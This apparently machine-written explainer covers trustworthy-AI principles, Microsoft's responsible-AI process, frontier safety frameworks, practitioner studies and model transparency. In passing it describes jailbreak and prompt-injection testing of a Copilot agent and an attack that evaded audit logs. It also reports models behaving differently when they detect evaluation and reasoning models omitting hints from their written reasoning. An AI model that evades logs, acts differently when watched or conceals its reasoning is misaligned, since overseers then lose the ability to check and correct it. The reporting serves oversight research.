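# Trustworthy AI: what responsible-AI principles require in practice and where they conflict with the race to build stronger models

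## What does "trustworthy AI" mean, and who set its principles?

Trustworthy AI is artificial intelligence whose behaviour, makers and oversight give people good reason to rely on it. It became a policy goal in the late 2010s, when governments, international bodies and companies began to publish principles for AI. Responsible AI refers to the work organisations do towards that goal, which includes writing policies, creating roles, running tests and deciding what to do afterwards. Lists of principles differ in length, but nearly all include transparency, fairness and robustness.

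Most discussions of trustworthy AI start from texts by three public bodies: an expert group appointed by the European Commission; the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which has 38 mostly wealthy member countries; and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards agency. Companies are not legally required to follow any of these texts.

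### Where the principles came from

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up its independent High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018. According to *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019), the group had to write ethics guidelines and recommendations on policy and investment. In its draft guidelines, which the Commission published in December 2018, the group called trustworthy AI "our north star" and gave it two components, technical reliability and respect for rights, regulation and core values. The draft drew more than 500 comments. In the final text, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), published on 8 April 2019, the group wrote that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. Lawful means complying with all applicable laws, and robust covers both the technology and its social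 setting. The draft had put law and ethics under one heading. Separating them matters because a company can obey the law and still act in ways the group would call unethical.

Under these three parts the group set seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
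- accountability

Some are broader than their names suggest. Well-being includes that of future generations and other living beings. Accountability includes redress for people whom a system has harmed and auditability, which means that someone can examine the algorithms, data and design process. The group offered three arrangements for oversight. A person may take part in each decision (in the loop), monitor the system and step in when necessary (on the loop), or decide whether and how anyone uses the system (in command).

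The OECD developed its principles at almost the same time. More than 50 experts from governments, business, trade unions, universities and civil society met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. On 22 May 2019 ministers adopted the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first AI standard agreed between governments. It has five principles for everyone who builds or runs AI, and five recommendations for governments. The principles cover inclusive growth and well-being; human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability.

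The OECD's members have revised the text twice. In November 2023 they changed the definition of an AI system, partly to clarify that it covers systems that generate content. In May 2024 they added passages on misinformation and misuse, and a demand that people be able to override, repair or retire a system that risks causing undue harm. According to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, 47 jurisdictions adhere to the text, including the European Union.

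In a 2020 law, the US Congress directed NIST to write guidance. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) is the resulting voluntary guide for organisations of any size or sector. More than 240 companies, universities, civil-society groups and public bodies contributed over 18 months, according to NIST's overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*. Half of the guide covers work inside an organisation, under the headings govern, map, measure and manage. The other half includes a chapter, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), that lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system: validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy protection; and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias.

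NIST gives its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI different roles. Validity and reliability form the base, since a system that does not do its job cannot earn trust by being private or open. Accountability and transparency relate to all the others. NIST also says trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", so a high score on one does not make up for failure on another.

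The American text is also the most exposed to politics. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, and a revision is in progress. The agency's web page for the whole subject, NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), had that new title after an update on 30 September 2026 and still included the risk framework.

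### Three principles in three wordings

In plain words, an AI system is transparent when the people who use it, oversee it or are affected by its decisions can find out that it is AI, how it works and what its limits are. It is fair when it does not treat people worse, without good reason, because of the group they belong to. It is robust when it keeps working properly, and fails safely, as conditions change or someone tries to break it. The official definitions differ from these and from one another.

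| Principle | EU expert group, from the European Commission | OECD, as revised in 2024 | NIST, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Data, systems and business models are open to view and traceable. Explanations suit the person who receives them. People know that they are dealing with AI, and what it can and cannot do. | Those who build or run AI give meaningful information, so that people understand its limits, know when they are dealing with it and can challenge its output. | The extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it, whether or not they know that they do. |
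| Fairness | No unfair bias. Systems are accessible to all, regardless of disability, and the people concerned have a say throughout. | No principle of its own: non-discrimination, equality and fairness stand among the human rights and democratic values that AI actors should respect. | Concern for equality and equity, through work on harmful bias and discrimination. |
| Robustness | Systems are resilient, secure, accurate, reliable and reproducible, with a fallback plan. | Systems function appropriately, without unreasonable risk, in normal use, foreseeable misuse and adverse conditions. | The ability to maintain performance "under a variety of circumstances". |

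These differences matter to anyone who has to test a system. NIST's definition of robustness, taken from an international technical standard, concerns steady performance in changing circumstances. NIST covers attacks mainly under a separate heading, "secure and resilient", while the EU group and the OECD put robustness and security together. A developer could call a model robust in NIST's sense because it answers well in unfamiliar settings, even if an attacker can still get it to give dangerous instructions.

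On transparency, the OECD's members ask for an explanation of how a system reached an output only "where feasible and useful". A developer can plausibly argue that a full explanation is not feasible for a large language model, which produces text from billions of learned numerical values. NIST distinguishes three ideas that people often group together as transparency. In its terms, transparency concerns what happened in a system, explainability concerns how the system reached a decision, and interpretability concerns why it reached that decision and what the decision means to the user.

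Fairness is the most loosely defined of these principles. NIST says that perceptions of fairness differ among cultures and may change with the application. It adds that a system without harmful bias can still be unfair, for example if its predictions are balanced across demographic groups but people with disabilities cannot use it.

### Being trusted and deserving trust

The EU group and the OECD's members both wanted people to use AI and saw distrust as an obstacle, a motive that has little to do with ethics. In its draft, the EU group argued that people will fully benefit from AI only if they can trust it. The OECD's members call trustworthiness a key factor in the spread and adoption of the technology.

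Surveys can measure how much people trust an AI system, and advertising, habit or a friendly tone can raise that trust without any change to the system. Whether the system deserves trust depends on the system itself and on the people answerable for it. Patients may believe a chatbot that gives fluent but wrong medical advice, and doctors may ignore a diagnostic tool that has passed every trial. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, discussing public institutions and professions in her 2002 Reith Lectures, argued that people need ways to place trust well and to withhold it from those who do not merit it. A general rise in trust would not give people the means to do this.

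Transparency helps people judge whether an AI system deserves their trust. NIST observes that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair, but that it is difficult to determine whether an opaque one is. Without information about a system's tests and failures, the public can only guess how much to trust it.

### Principles and rules

A principle is an aim, such as "AI systems should be transparent." A rule is a requirement on a particular person or company, usually with a penalty for ignoring it, for example "The developer must publish the results of these tests before release or pay a fine." Operationalising a principle means turning it into a requirement that someone can carry out and someone else can check, and this is most of the work.

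The EU group first drafted a list of questions for each of its seven requirements. Organisations tested it between June and December 2019, and the group published the final version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, in July 2020. The list is for self-assessment, so developers judge their own answers. NIST asks organisations to use human judgment in choosing the measures of trustworthiness and the thresholds a system should meet.

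The OECD's members reasonably wanted a text flexible enough to last in a fast-moving field, since detailed rules for the image classifiers and credit-scoring systems of 2019 would have fitted today's chatbots badly. But that flexibility lets two companies endorse the same principle, do quite different things, and both claim to honour it. The OECD's text also has no legal force. It is a Recommendation, a political commitment that adhering governments are expected to do their best to fulfil.

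### The charge of ethics washing

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher who sat on the EU's expert group, attacked the group's guidelines in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019, the month they came out. His article made the term "ethics washing" widely known. Modeled on "greenwashing", it describes companies sponsoring ethical debate and signing ethical principles to look responsible and delay binding laws. By his account, only four of the group's 52 members were ethicists, and industry was heavily represented. He had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. Other members objected to the expression, and the published guidelines use "critical concerns" instead.

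Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute reached a similar conclusion in "Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI" (2019), without assuming bad faith. He noticed that AI principles resemble those of medical ethics and asked whether they could work the same way. Doctors share the aim of patient health and owe the patient a duty of loyalty. Their profession has long-established norms and methods for applying them to hard cases, and courts and licensing bodies can punish doctors who break those norms. AI development has no close equivalent to any of this. An engineer answers to an employer, who answers to shareholders, and the person whom the system harms may never have dealt with either. Mittelstadt also argues that agreement on a word such as fairness can hide deep disagreement about what it requires.

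Defenders of the principles can fairly argue that, in the long run, voluntary texts can help prepare the way for binding ones. The OECD reports that the European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations use its definition of an AI system in their laws or guidance, and the EU has since passed a binding AI Act. Metzinger was disappointed with the European guidelines but still thought them the best available anywhere. Mittelstadt argued that principles alone are not enough and need institutions to back them.

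This answer doesn't address the years before a law arrives, when a company keeps a burdensome promise only if it wants to and outsiders may be unable to check whether it has. Metzinger's evidence about motives is the testimony of one dissatisfied participant, which is thin support for a claim about a whole industry. Mittelstadt's argument is therefore stronger, since even a sincere company has nobody to hold it to its word when keeping it becomes burdensome.

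### Can anyone trust a machine?

Another objection concerns the word "trustworthy". During the consultation on the draft guidelines, the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch and a group of Swiss researchers submitted comments titled *'Trustworthy AI' is not an appropriate framework* (2019). Metzinger held that only human beings can be trustworthy.

The argument that AI cannot be trustworthy rests on a distinction that the philosopher Annette Baier drew in "Trust and Antitrust" (1986). To rely on something is to count on it to behave in a certain way. To trust someone is to count on their goodwill as well, which is why a friend can betray us but a shelf cannot. If an AI system has no goodwill, it can be reliable or unreliable, but calling it trustworthy mistakes what kind of thing it is. Talk of an AI that "broke our trust" also draws attention away from the company that released it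 and the official who approved it, the only parties anyone can question, fine or sue. Critics add that "trustworthy" has come to cover everything good one might want from a machine, which makes it hard to test whether a system is trustworthy.

The wording of the documents partly answers this objection. The OECD's members address the principles on transparency, human rights and accountability to "AI actors", the organisations and individuals with an active role in a system's lifecycle. Only the principle on robustness has the system as its subject. NIST calls trustworthiness a social concept and ties it to the behaviour of the organisations that build and run a system. On this reading, "trustworthy AI" is shorthand for a reliable machine run by people who are accountable for it, and the term is harmless as long as everyone remembers that it includes those people.

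The comparison with a shelf is harder to apply to current systems. A model that carries out long tasks by itself can mislead its user in ways a shelf cannot, and "reliance" may be too weak a word for what the user then needs. But a user who is harmed still has a claim only on the model's makers, not on the model, so the critics' practical point holds even if "reliance" is the wrong word.

### The companies at the frontier

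The European, OECD and American principles apply to a bank with a credit model as much as to a laboratory with a chatbot. Competition puts the most strain on them at the frontier developers, a small group of companies that train general-purpose AI models as strong, or nearly as strong, as any that exist. The American ones include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google, Meta and xAI, and the Chinese ones include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. They compete for users, business customers, investors' money, a limited pool of researchers and the specialised chips used to train models. Several also want to be first to build AI that matches or surpasses people at most intellectual work.

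These prizes reinforce one another, because a stronger model attracts customers and investors, whose money buys the chips for the next one. Ben Cottier, Robi Rahman and colleagues estimated in "The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models" (2024) that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and that if the trend continued, the largest training runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. A company that has spent so much on a model has a strong reason to release it before a rival makes it obsolete.

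The OECD's members hoped that developers would compete on trustworthiness as they do on price or speed. In the preamble to their 2019 Recommendation, they wrote of turning it "into a competitive parameter in the global marketplace". This would require buyers to be able to tell which system is more trustworthy before they choose, and to care about harms to other people as well as to themselves. If either condition fails, a developer who spends three extra months on tests releases its system later and gets little credit for the testing.

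## How does a company turn a principle into daily work?

To put a principle into practice, a company writes it into an internal policy and breaks the policy into requirements. Each requirement has an owner, who tests the system and records the results. Reviewers use those records at a release gate, where a product must pass stated checks before it can proceed. After release, staff monitor the product. The steps depend on one another. If a requirement has no owner, nobody tests it, and without written results a reviewer has to take the product team's word.

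### One requirement at Microsoft

Microsoft has published much of its internal rulebook, so outsiders can follow a single requirement through these steps. The company has six principles: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. It carries them out through its Responsible AI Standard, a policy it first wrote in 2019. It released the second version to the public (Microsoft, 2022). According to the post introducing that version, each principle breaks down into goals, each goal into requirements for product teams, and some requirements come with tools (Microsoft, 2022).

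Human oversight is one of the five goals under accountability, and it says Microsoft's AI systems should have "capabilities that support informed human oversight and control". Copilot Cowork is a good product to test against this goal. It is an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks as well as answering questions, and it can send emails with attachments and manage an office worker's calendar. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) does not cite numbered requirements in its account of Cowork's release, and the company rewrote the Standard at around the time Cowork came out, so the match with the 2022 text is an inference.

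Under the 2022 text, a team first names the people who will operate, oversee and control the system. It records them in an Impact Assessment, a form it fills in early and reviewers must approve before development starts. For Cowork, the obvious overseers are the worker who gives it a task and the administrator of the employer's account. Microsoft assigns internal responsibility separately. Staff called responsible AI champions work with division-level leaders and help product groups apply the Standard. Above them is a council of corporate vice presidents that meets quarterly, led jointly by the company's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott.

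Overseers must be able to understand what the system is for, how to use it, how to interpret its behaviour, and when and how to override or interrupt it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The team then designs features that make this possible. Cowork, for example, displays its actions in the conversation and asks for approval before it sends or modifies anything, unless the user gave permission in the original instruction. A worker who types "write the reply and send it" may therefore never see the reply.

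The team then has to choose how to test whether each overseer can do the job in realistic conditions, and run the test on a version close to the one it will release. The Cowork team ran custom evaluations of harmful output, of whether the agent kept to its task, and of two kinds of attack. Jailbreaks are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, and cross-prompt injections are instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent reads. Microsoft says the results "showed a higher degree of resistance" but gives no figures or baseline for the comparison. These evaluations also test the agent, whereas the oversight goal concerns the person overseeing it. Microsoft reports no test of whether a user facing the twentieth approval request of the day would notice a wrong attachment.

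The team documents its results for the reviewers, and the public gets a shorter account. For Cowork, the public account was an application card, which describes the product's capabilities, intended uses and limitations. Microsoft published 20 such cards for applications and platforms between January 2026 and the release of its report.

The Standard tells teams to define release criteria for human oversight, but it sets no minimum scores. If the system misses a criterion, the team consults the reviewers and writes a plan for managing the gap until it can close it. The text of this goal doesn't forbid release in the meantime. That is sensible for a trivial shortfall, since few products meet every target, but a team with a launch date will find it much easier to write a plan than to delay.

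Some gates are stricter. The team behind a Microsoft agent that answers customers' product questions halts deployment if scores on automated checks fall below a set level. Engineers can also write legal and safety requirements as rules that software applies automatically, a method called compliance-as-code. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) describes systems that block an update if the model misses a safety threshold or lacks a verifiable record of its origins. Fatigue and deadlines don't affect how software applies these rules, though someone can still change them. The method suits requirements that can be measured. It is much harder to write code that checks whether a user understands when to interrupt an agent.

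Cowork also went through a Sensitive Use review, which Microsoft carries out when a foreseeable use or misuse of a system could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Microsoft released the agent through an early programme in late March 2026 and to all customers in June.

From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft carried out more than 450 Sensitive Use reviews and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features, or about ten of the latter per working day. To handle this volume, the company has employees answer a few factual questions, and software then directs them to the requirements that apply to their product. Microsoft does not say how many products reviewers delayed or refused, though outsiders could learn more about the review process from that number than from the number of reviews.

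Monitoring after release shows whether the earlier steps work in real use. In 2025 the Microsoft Security Response Center, which investigates reported faults, received more than 11,000 submissions, and more than 600 of them became full AI safety or security cases. Outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving an entry in the audit log, the central record of what users and administrators do. An administrator relying on that log could not have seen this happening. Microsoft searched more than 90 million security logs from another system, found no evidence of harm to customers, and repaired the fault.

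### The second system: safety frameworks

Frontier developers have product rules for particular uses of a system, such as an email agent in an office. They also publish safety frameworks, which set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when a model has them. These frameworks apply to the underlying model and cover a few capabilities that could contribute to very large-scale harm whatever product uses the model.

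OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework is a clear example of the steps. It begins with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which OpenAI must strengthen its safeguards. The framework sets a High and a Critical threshold in each of the three areas it tracks: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice make a known biological or chemical threat. Critical is for models that could open up entirely new routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

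Staff then evaluate the model. They start with automated tests, which are quick enough to run often, and move on to slower work such as red teaming, in which experts try to make the model do harm as an attacker would. Because the thresholds are described in words rather than set as scores, someone has to judge whether a high mark on virology questions means that a novice would get real help in a laboratory. When the answer is unclear, a developer can treat the threshold as crossed. OpenAI did so for biology when it released its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, while saying that it had no definitive evidence that the model had crossed it.

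Researchers at Microsoft found that reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. The models were more likely to comply with a harmful request when the prompt presented it as hypothetical. A company that tests only with obviously artificial prompts may therefore overestimate or underestimate how safely a model will behave with customers.

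OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before it releases a model at the High level. At the Critical level, it also needs them during development, because a model that dangerous could do damage without being released, either inside the company or after a theft. Safeguards include training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring accounts, restricting access and protecting the model's files.

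Someone must then sign off on the model. At OpenAI, staff write one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, reviews both and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process and can reverse the decision. Anthropic's 2024 policy gave the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the framework Microsoft published in February 2025, the executives in charge of AI governance or their delegates decide.

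All these signatories work for the developer or sit on its board. There is a reasonable case for this, because they know the model best and have the authority to stop a release. But they are also responsible for revenue and launch dates, and their companies can rewrite the frameworks, as several have done.

Microsoft has begun to join its two systems. Its rewritten Standard has core requirements for every model, platform and application, and additional ones for particular situations, including frontier models and agents. A team that follows the requirements for frontier models should also meet the safety framework's requirements. In early 2026 the company also clarified how it tracks two dangers in that framework, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

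### What people who do the work report

These documents set out what staff should do, and researchers have mostly studied what staff actually do by asking them. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, August 2026) reviews 161 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to August 2025 that involved people working on AI in industry. Interviews were the most common method, used in 106 papers with an average of 27 participants, while 28 papers used surveys, 26 used workshops and only two used controlled experiments. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, but the review's conclusions are not favorable to the industry.

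Most participants were in the United States, the United Kingdom and the rest of Europe. The exact shares are unclear, because the reviewers report American participants in 130 papers in one passage and in about 38% of papers in another. Only nine papers included anyone from Asia, so the review offers little evidence about Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

Deng and colleagues found progress between studies from 2019 to 2022 and those since 2023. In the earlier studies, many developers had not thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work. Those who tested for bias often did so on their own initiative or after a public embarrassment, and participants in one study had been told to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities". The later studies describe dedicated roles, established procedures for fairness testing and routine documentation, which for some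 staff now counts towards their performance targets. The best evidence of a change in attitudes comes from a researcher who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023 and found a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as an important issue.

Throughout, the main obstacle has been that companies often give responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development, as more than 120 of the 161 papers report. Deng and colleagues attribute the resulting shortages to fast-paced, profit-driven organisations.

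Deadlines are a large part of the problem. Staff told researchers that they had to fit responsible-AI work into schedules set by model developers or product teams, which left unrealistically little time to evaluate fairness or privacy. In studies from 2024 and 2025, participants said they had checked for bias only superficially because they lacked time. Leaders often pushed back when responsible-AI work would cost money or delay a launch. As in Microsoft's procedure, these companies had a test and a person responsible for it, but that person did not set the schedule.

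Managers also put core model development first when they assign engineers, which leaves few people with the skills for fairness testing or explaining a model's output. Designers, user researchers and policy specialists are even scarcer, and their jobs are often insecure. People who stay take on work outside their formal roles, and many papers cite the shortage as a major cause of burnout. Some avoid the field because other projects have more resources.

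Many of those who remain fear that their work is turning into box-ticking. When time is short, people fill in documentation only for compliance and run evaluations only to have done them. Lack of knowledge makes this worse. A 2023 study found that many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding them, then used the ones they picked to argue that a model was fair. An organisation can meet the letter of a testing requirement this way and learn nothing. The reviewers also report that lack of training appears in more than 120 papers, so low priority is not the only widespread problem.

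Startups find it harder than large companies to put principles into practice. People in small firms told researchers that they saw the point of checking for bias or explaining a model's decisions, but that the pressure to survive left little room for either. Startups generally have no team dedicated to this work, so their written policies are weak evidence of what they do.

Staff who want resources for responsible-AI work can appeal to reputation and long-term profit. Microsoft claims in its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* that its customers, too, have found that "building trustworthy AI is good for business". Some practitioners distrust this argument, because a company that does the work for its reputation may stop at what the public can see. Staff can also point to customer requests, which are more concrete. In two recent studies, explainability work gained support once customers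 visibly asked for it.

Regulation is a powerful argument for responsible-AI work, particularly in companies that already have legal and compliance departments. Managers find it harder to refuse a legal condition for selling in a market than an ethical request. Laws can help even before they take effect, as the EU AI Act did when staff cited it. But studies of finance, healthcare and recruitment, where anti-discrimination and privacy laws already applied, found that companies formally required fairness testing while rarely providing the support or expertise to do it.

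### How far to trust interviews

Interviews are good at showing how pressure works. A published policy won't record that a team had a week for an evaluation that needed a month, or that a manager sighed when someone raised the subject. People who were there can describe this and explain why a procedure that looks complete on paper produces shallow results. When teams in different countries and industries independently describe the same pressure, it is unlikely to be just a few people's grievance.

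They are much weaker on how common the problem is and what it causes. People who agree to discuss responsible AI probably care about it more than their colleagues do, and almost any specialist will say that their specialty needs more staff. The figure of 120 is a count of papers, not companies or employees, and a paper that mentions the problem in passing counts as much as one that investigates it in depth. Evidence of progress has a similar flaw, because more staff will say they care about fairness as companies come to expect it of them.

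Interviews also cannot show that a lack of time made a product more harmful, or that competition caused the lack of time, since departments compete for budget even at companies with no close rival. To separate these explanations, researchers would need release records, staffing figures and incident rates from companies under different degrees of competitive pressure, which companies seldom share. The interviews are therefore good evidence that companies often give safety and fairness work low priority, but only suggestive evidence about the effect of competition between companies.

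Engineering research is also short of evidence from real use. A November 2026 review by Nirujan and colleagues narrowed 2,590 records to 44 studies of tools for putting responsible AI into working systems. Many of the studies propose a design or a prototype, and fewer test one in realistic production. The tools tend to cover isolated steps, such as spotting a change in the data or keeping an audit record, and rarely connect monitoring, documentation and the people responsible. The selection of studies is somewhat shaky, and another pair of screeners might have chosen a noticeably different set. When the two screeners judged full texts, their agreement was 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, before they settled their differences by discussion.

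### Is there a gap at all?

In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) argue against the assumption, made in most of this research, that companies fall short of their principles in practice and that better tools, training or incentives would close the gap. Their paper, also from November, reports interviews with 14 people who design or govern AI systems meant to combat human trafficking. They chose this field because people in it are strongly committed to a social purpose, so indifference to ethics is unlikely to explain differences in practice.

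On one view, people can work out what a principle requires only when they meet a particular dataset or group of users. Many of the decisive choices look purely technical. A developer who trains a system to find trafficking in online advertisements has to decide which features count as signs of it, and some features of escort advertisements that developers use also occur in consensual sex work. The choice affects who may come under police suspicion, yet a team may record it as a question of data quality. An investigator may focus first on evidence and detection, while someone from a support organisation may focus first on the safety of the people in the data, so both can sincerely endorse fairness and still build different systems.

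Do-Ngoc and Carmel follow a concern through four moments. Someone has to notice it, judge that it matters, have the power to act, and get the result built into the system or its rules. The concern can be lost at any of these moments. This exposes a weakness in company procedures, because an Impact Assessment contains only the harms that somebody on the team recognised as harms. A stricter release gate would therefore not help with a problem that nobody recorded.

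Fourteen interviews in an unusual field cannot support a general account of the industry, and the two researchers do not treat their participants as representative. They also accept that commercial incentives can plausibly explain why technology companies depart from their commitments, which is partly why they looked elsewhere. Their argument therefore adds to the findings about deadlines but does not replace them. A developer may fail to see a harm, and extra time will not help unless someone else points it out. But "gap" is still an accurate word when a team knows which test it should run and has no time to run it before launch.

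## What does transparency require, and how much do developers disclose?

Customers, researchers and officials mostly have to rely on what a company chooses to publish, while its internal reviewers can read test results and question engineers. For a developer, transparency means deciding what to disclose and to whom.

A developer can describe a model's training data, the amount of computing used to train it, its test results, its known limits and any incidents in which it caused harm. After release, the developer can publish figures on how people use the model and what effects this has. For reasoning models, it can also publish the written reasoning.

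Different groups need different information about a model. Someone using a chatbot needs to know that it is AI, where it tends to fail and whether the company stores the conversation. A business that builds a product on the model takes on some of its risks, so it also needs to know when the model will change and whether the training data could lead to lawsuits. Auditors need access to the model and to test prompts on dangerous subjects, which should not be made public. The public needs overall figures on use and harm, because no single customer sees enough to notice a pattern. A confidential briefing to a government laboratory may do a lot for safety without helping a customer choose between two products.

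NIST distinguishes transparency from explainability, and disclosing facts about a model does not explain any one of its outputs. Suppose a bank uses a language model to help assess loans and turns an applicant down. She might learn from a thorough report on the model that it makes more mistakes with some kinds of application, but not why the bank refused hers. An explanation of the bank's decision would help her contest it but would not show whether the model treats other people unfairly.

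Explaining a single output is harder, and a model's own account of its reasoning is unreliable. In "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints to the answers in test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time.

### Three developers' cards

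The main document frontier developers publish about a model is its system card, a report on its tests, known risks and safeguards. The system card grew out of the model card, which Margaret Mitchell, Simone Wu and colleagues proposed in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" (2019) as a short record of what a model is for, how well it works for different groups of people and which uses to avoid. Google still uses the older name.

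OpenAI released its strongest public model on 3 September 2026 together with the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The card is long, and much of it covers safety tests, including how often the model resisted attacks and how it handled conversations about self-harm. OpenAI also reports unwelcome results, including that the model reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. But the section on data and training describes the data in one sentence, which says the datasets were diverse and that OpenAI filtered them, partly to reduce personal information.

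OpenAI gives more detail, though it is often vague, in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a separate form based on an EU template. For the amount of text, OpenAI ticks the highest box, "More than 10 trillion tokens" (a token is a word or part of one). The only dataset it names is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Where the template asks for the most relevant domain names crawled, OpenAI lists categories such as patent repositories and legal resources. It mentions partnerships without naming a partner. It dates its crawled material from about March 2013, more than two years before the company existed, and does not explain who collected the early part.

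Anthropic's cards also concentrate on testing. Its February *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 covers safeguards, users' wellbeing, honesty, safety in agent tasks and alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its makers intend. Its *System Card* (2026) of 1 September covers a single model released in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards. Anthropic has been much less open about what goes into its models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an annual scoring of developers' disclosures, gave the company at most 3 of 34 points for disclosing the data, computing and other resources behind Claude 4.

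Google's cards often refer readers to other cards. For data processing, hardware and software, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* refers them to the card for Gemini 3.6 Flash, the model it builds on. This avoids repetition, but readers have to piece the account together. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), the company said it was including more essential information than before. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* is a public list of the cards, but for most models it shows only when the card was last updated. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported in April that Google had released that model without a card. The list now dates the card 27 June 2025, which doesn't show when the first version appeared.

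### Can an outsider check a card?

Outsiders can check some of the claims in a card. On 22 September OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench scores because it had set up the test wrongly. HealthBench is a set of medical conversations that OpenAI had already published, so another team could have run the test and found the error. OpenAI also worked with Gray Swan, an outside company that builds automated attacks on AI systems, to test resistance to prompt injection.

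Other results are much harder to check. The "Production Benchmarks" in the Astra card use conversations modelled on difficult cases from real use, and privacy is a good reason not to publish such conversations. OpenAI also ran these tests without the filters and other safeguards that surround the model in the product, so a researcher with an ordinary ChatGPT account would be testing something different. The same difficulty applies to Anthropic's September card, since a researcher with general access can test Fable but not Mythos.

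Readers also have to judge whether the results support the developer's conclusions. OpenAI says Astra is "better aligned" than its predecessor, partly because it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. A reviewer on the forum LessWrong objects in *GPT-6 Astra* that scores on everyday tasks cannot support broad claims about alignment. OpenAI conceded much of this point six days after publication, when it expanded the card's account of its limitations and added that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

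Wording can also mislead someone who reads only the card. The blogger thezvi noted in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic described a new threshold for biological and chemical danger as a clarification in that model's card but as a revision in its own policy.

### How the Transparency Index works

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their flagship foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others can build on. Each of its 100 questions is worth one point. In the 2025 edition, 34 questions cover what goes into the model, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects afterwards.

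Some companies submit a report answering the questions, and the researchers search public sources for companies that don't. Two researchers then score each answer independently. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Companies had a week to submit corrections or new information, and many discussed their scores at length. This process raised scores by almost 10 points on average.

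Developers earn points for disclosing information, not for behaving well. A developer that reports alarming risk results earns the same point as one that reports reassuring results. A developer can also earn a point by disclosing that it lacks a piece of information and naming the supplier that has it.

Developers averaged 37 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index in 2023. Meta scored highest that year, with 54 for Llama 2, and Amazon lowest, with 12, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The average rose to 58 in 2024, when the top score was 85, and fell to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest in any edition, while xAI and the image-model developer Midjourney each scored 14. The December 2025 edition is still the current one on the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

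Wan and colleagues found the largest gaps in training data, computing and what happens after release:

| Information | Companies that disclosed it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 2 |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| Evidence on how well safeguards work | 3 |
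| Size of the training data | 5 |
| Sources of licensed data | 1 |
| Computing used in the final training run | 2 |
| Cost of building the model | 2 |
| Detailed figures on how much people use the model | 0 |
| Overlap between the training data and the test questions | 0 |

The last row matters because a model can score well on questions it saw in training. Unless developers report how much the test questions overlap with the training data, it is difficult to know how far to trust a published score.

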